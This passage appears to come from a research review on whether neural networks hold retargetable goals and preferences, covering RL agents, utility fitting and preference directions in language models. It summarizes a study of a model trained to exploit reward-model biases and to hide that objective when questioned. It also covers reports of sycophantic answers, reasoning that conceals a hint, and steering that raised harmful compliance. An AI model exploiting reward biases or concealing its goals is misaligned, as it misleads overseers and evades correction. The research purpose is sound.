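The Sokoban network partly fits the second assumption. Its extension filters and its way of handling walls should work for a target on any square. But it plans only by pushing boxes along paths, and it isn't clear how to redirect that process toward a goal such as keeping the boxes apart. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-searching transformer is easier to redirect, since one only has to name another node, but it can't take any other kind of goal. Researchers can overwrite the maze agent's representation of a location. No one has shown that any of these networks contains a concept like "what the user intends", so the first assumption remains untested here.

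Some commenters on Wentworth's post doubt that trained networks will have a search process general enough to retarget. They argue that search takes a lot of computation, so training should favour shortcuts that suit the goal the network was trained on. One gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle aim at keeping as many pawns as possible. But its rules for judging positions and its stored endgames are all designed for winning, so they would be of little help.

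Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. The experiments give each side some support. Sokoban's extension filters are the kind of shortcut Wentworth describes, because they work for any target square. The maze agent's tendency to head towards the corner is the kind the critics have in mind. It was useful while the cheese was always near the corner, but now it makes the agent harder to steer to distant squares.

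A search can break a problem into smaller ones and call itself on each, so it can have several targets. Wentworth would replace only the target of the outermost search and let the inner targets vary as needed to reach it. Injecting "green" into one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets replaced, at most, the target of an inner search.

### Attempts in a transformer and a toy network

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes a preliminary attempt to retarget a transformer with about 5 million parameters. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and earns rewards for tasks such as gathering materials and making tools. Probes on its activations accurately predicted its next achievement or the next item it would gather, but probes on the raw game state did equally well, because the sensible next step is usually obvious. Steering with vectors from the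 activation probes didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent further, each on a single new reward, such as killing cows or making torches, while keeping the changes to the weights small. Transplanting only the most-changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million, into the original agent was enough for it to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy. Transplanting the weights for two rewards at once usually made the agent pursue both.

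These edits resemble a change of preference more than the cheese edits do, because they worked over 1,000 episodes and didn't depend on where a particular cow stood. But they may also have made the agent better at hunting cows, which would raise its reward even if its preferences stayed the same. Placing a cow and a zombie at equal distances and seeing which one the agent attacks would help separate these two explanations. The author suspects that the edits strengthen reflexes tied to particular tasks and finds no sign of long-term planning that could be redirected to another goal. If so, we can't learn from the experiment whether planning survives a change of goal. The method also needs new training for each reward, whereas Wentworth's proposal would reuse a search that the network already has.

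*Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) sets up a simpler test, using a small network that isn't a transformer. The agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle, and training alternates between rewarding the purple key and rewarding the blue one. The author hoped to edit the network to make it collect a key of a colour it had never been trained to collect, but had not yet tried.

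The design is useful because the agent's preferred colour can change while every key stays where it is. For an edit to count as a change of preference, the agent should go to the key of the new colour wherever it is, and avoid the obstacle as well as before. The network should also still represent each key's colour correctly. If the agent collected yellow keys only because the network now represented yellow as blue, the edit would have changed a belief rather than a preference.

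## Have preferences that select targets been found in language models?

Researchers have found features and directions in language models that influence choices in several unrelated contexts, as a preference would. The closest case is a model that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal. In ordinary models, the best evidence is a direction that tracks which tasks the model favours. But no published study appears to have traced such a preference to a planned target, one that the model represents before writing the words that lead up to it.

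### A model trained to please reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. If the reward model has biases, the language model may learn to exploit them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed the biases of reward models. The researchers then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit some of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model also began to exploit the biases they had left out of this stage. Training penalised any mention of the biases, so the model did not reveal them when asked.

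Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism with a transcoder of 10 million features. One feature represents the biases described in the invented study. In ordinary text it is active almost only in discussions of those biases, but it was active in all 100 short dialogues the researchers tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the markers for the human's and the assistant's turns, the same sentences activated it only once, on a request for a poem.

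In one dialogue, the user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes it, then adds a second poem that begins "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". According to the invented study, reward models give higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The attribution graph for the word "And" starts at the turn markers, which activate the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry then activate features for adding to a text that seems finished, which promote "And now".

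Suppressing the bias features changed the model's answers in three different dialogues.

| Request | Unwanted content | Trained directly? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line poem | A verse about the poem | No | 48% | 12% |
| Top law schools | Advice to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Top law schools | Reminder to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient | "Chocolate" | Yes | Chosen | "Vegetables" |

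The chocolate answer depended least on the bias features. Features for herbs and other cooking topics promoted "chocolate" directly, so training had apparently created a separate tendency to recommend chocolate in recipes.

The bias features may represent knowledge of what reward models score highly rather than a preference for high scores. Someone can know that a guest likes chocolate without wanting to serve it. If the features represent only knowledge, the preference would lie in whatever makes the model act on it, which probably includes the links from the bias features to the additions. Suppressing the features can't show which they represent, because the additions would disappear whether the model lost the knowledge or the preference.

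Researchers could suppress the features and ask the model factual questions about the study. If it still answered correctly but made no additions, lost knowledge couldn't be the explanation. They could also describe a new bias in the prompt, since fine-tuning also made the model more likely to act on new biases. If suppressing the same features stopped the model from exploiting the new bias, that would point to a general tendency to please reward models.

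The law-school dialogue comes closest to showing a preference acting on several targets. Before the model writes the first word of its addition, features for reporting emergencies and features for voting are both active. The bias features feed into both, and so support two possible endings. To confirm that these are planned targets, researchers would have to suppress only the emergency features and see whether the model wrote the reminder to vote instead. Lindsey and colleagues don't report this experiment.

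The case shows that a language model can have a shared mechanism that promotes different behaviours in different contexts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers already knew the goal and the training documents had given the model a concept that united the biases. A preference that developed without such documents might not be concentrated in a few features.

### Working back from a suggested answer

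A user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times a cosine and suggested that the answer was 4. The model took 4 as its target and worked backwards to a cosine of 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", for "5" or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8.

The graph therefore shows the target and the backward step, but not a tendency to agree with the user. The model may have adopted the user's number out of sycophancy, or it may have treated the user's claim to have worked out the answer by hand as evidence, because it can't calculate this cosine itself. The second explanation would also explain why it ignored wrong suggestions for the square root of 64, which it can calculate. Researchers could test this explanation by varying how reliable the suggestion seems. A model that used the suggestion as evidence should follow a textbook more often than a user who admits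 to guessing.

A model can also represent a suggestion without adopting it. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes on Qwen and Gemma models, applied to activations from the end of the reasoning, could identify the option hinted at in a multiple-choice question with over 86% accuracy, even when the written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Accuracy was also high when the model went on to choose a different option. Something other than the presence of the hint must therefore determine whether the model follows it. Identifying that factor would require finding an edit that changes how often the model agrees with users on many kinds of question.

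### Fitting utilities to choices

Other researchers have looked for preferences that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the model's choices as well as possible. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

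$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

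The researchers did not edit these activations, so the probes don't show that the models use the utilities to choose. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another language model played people drawn from US census data. Agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training and test questions came from the same pool of 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. The model could have learned a new rank for each outcome without changing any general preference.

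Some evidence suggests that the rankings matter outside these paired choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 36.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards, so its new ranking influenced its open answers about as weakly as the old one.

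One reason for doubt is that a model sometimes answers "A" whichever outcome carries that label. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. When the researchers averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, the utilities fitted the models' other choices much better. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar across seven languages and several changes of wording. These results are good evidence against the claim that the choices are noise, but the probes may still be detecting topics, because a topic detector could predict the utilities of a model that consistently favours some topics.

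### A direction for favoured tasks

Gilg and colleagues tested the topic explanation. They fitted utilities to choices among 6,000 tasks and trained linear probes to predict those utilities from the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. For comparison, they trained a probe on a separate text-embedding model, which represents what a task is about but doesn't choose between tasks. The probes on both language models predicted the utilities better, and by a wider margin on topics left out of training.

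They then kept the tasks the same and changed the persona. They gave Gemma harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them, each with a response that fulfilled the request. For the ordinary assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher. The embedding probe still scored the harmful versions lower, although the gap narrowed from 3.23 to 1.01. This is evidence that the probe is not just a fixed topic detector, but the gap reversed only in Gemma at the end of the response. It shrank at the end of the request and in Qwen.

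The vector could instead measure how well a task suits the persona in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues point out that steering could make the evil character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, whereas greater obedience to its persona should have the opposite effect. They also used prompts with conflicting instructions, such as loving maths but finding cheese tedious, followed by a maths problem about cheese. These prompts don't specify which attitude should take priority, but changes in the probe's score closely tracked changes in the model's choices (a correlation of 0.88). They acknowledge that instruction following, or how much a task stands out in the prompt, could still explain some of their results.

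The possibility that the direction represents predicted approval is harder to rule out. An evil character might expect approval for different tasks than an assistant would, so a direction for approval could also reverse with the persona. Steering gives some evidence against the simplest version, in which the direction represents pleasing the user, because Gemma sometimes refused ordinary requests as beneath it under strong positive steering. A direct test would tell the model that the user will praise tasks it usually avoids and criticise tasks it usually chooses, then let it choose between them.

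Besides affecting choices between listed tasks, edits along the same direction shifted behaviour in contexts unlike those used to train the probe. Adding the direction throughout the text raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it from a harmless passage in a long business scenario made the model report an ethical problem there 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers subtracted it from a neutral passage elsewhere.

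In Qwen-3.5-122B, however, steering along the probe's direction had no comparable effect. This doesn't show that the larger model lacks such a preference, because a probe can find real information but supply a poor direction for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with the best directions for changing them. In one test, the two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

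*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to rely more on Gemma's steering results than on the probes. It uses a similar procedure with new stories to examine claims that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has directions for emotion concepts. Averages of fixed word vectors, which ignore context, reproduced the evidence that such concepts can be decoded on new topics, even in stories that never name the emotion. Successful decoding on new topics is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents more than word associations, but the persona and steering experiments test more than decoding.

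Even in Gemma, steering along the vector seems to change the scores of particular tasks rather than the preference that produces them. Changing the persona re-ranks many tasks at once, and the vector's readings change to match. But Gilg and colleagues haven't identified the part of the network that gives a task a high score under one persona and a low score under another.

### Value as expected success

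Several studies use the word "value" for something closer to confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used Claude to write conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash, from feedback of +1 or −1. They subtracted Qwen3-8B's activations just before the text satisfied the rule from those just after. The resulting axis reflects whether the model seems to be on the right track. Steering towards high value made Qwen3-8B less likely to reconsider its approach to maths problems, and steering towards low value made it more likely to.

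They also trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. The share of trials in which the favoured word had the highest value rose from 21% to 36.2%. The training data contained no measure of value, so a change in preference apparently altered the model's confidence. But when the researchers raised the value of an option in the prompt, the model didn't choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis probably reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, rather than how desirable it finds a word.

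Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that predict whether a model will answer correctly. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing the top 1% of these neurons in a single layer cut accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing random neurons had little effect. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, whose removal could damage the network for other reasons. Even if the result holds, a model's estimate of whether it will solve a problem doesn't explain why it aims for one solution rather than another.

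An estimate of value may not determine what a model does. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), researchers trained probes on language model agents to rank possible actions by value, including clicks in a simulated online shop. They compared this ranking with the agents' choices and concluded that the agents represent the values but don't choose by them. Leela similarly failed to play winning moves that its middle layers ranked first. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may define value differently, but assume that better actions still score higher. If that is wrong, the agent might be consistently following another preference.

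### Joining the two literatures

None of these studies of preference and value directions checked whether the model had a planned target. Studies of planning look for targets but not for the preferences that select them. For example, *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks inside coding models for sub-goals, such as merging two halves of a list, that are represented before the model writes the code and separately from the next tokens. Such a sub-goal is a planned target, but finding it wouldn't explain why the model chose that way of sorting over another.

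The missing experiment would change a preference and then measure the planned target before the model acts on it. Gemma-3-27B is a good candidate because researchers have already studied both its planning and its preferences. Maar and colleagues steered its answers from one noun to another, and Gilg and colleagues steered its choices between tasks.

Suppose researchers ask the model which instrument it would take up. "An oboe" and "a cello" are both reasonable answers, and the article depends on the noun. The researchers would first check Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. If they replace the planned noun before the model writes the article, both the article and the noun should change. They would then change the model's preferences without naming an instrument, perhaps by giving it a persona that likes deep sounds. They could use the model's choices between listed options to predict which answers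 to open-ended questions should change.

If the preference works by selecting a target, the model's representation of the noun should change before it writes "a" or "an". Restoring the old representation at that point should bring back the old answer without changing the persona's other choices. The persona's tastes should also affect planned answers about unrelated subjects, such as which voice to use for an audiobook.

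A persona prompt might lead the model to plan "cello" only because the words "deep" and "cello" often occur together. To avoid this, researchers could fine-tune the model on choices between listed options, leave instruments out of the training, and then ask the question without a persona. If the planned noun changed to match the new preference, word associations in the prompt couldn't explain the change.
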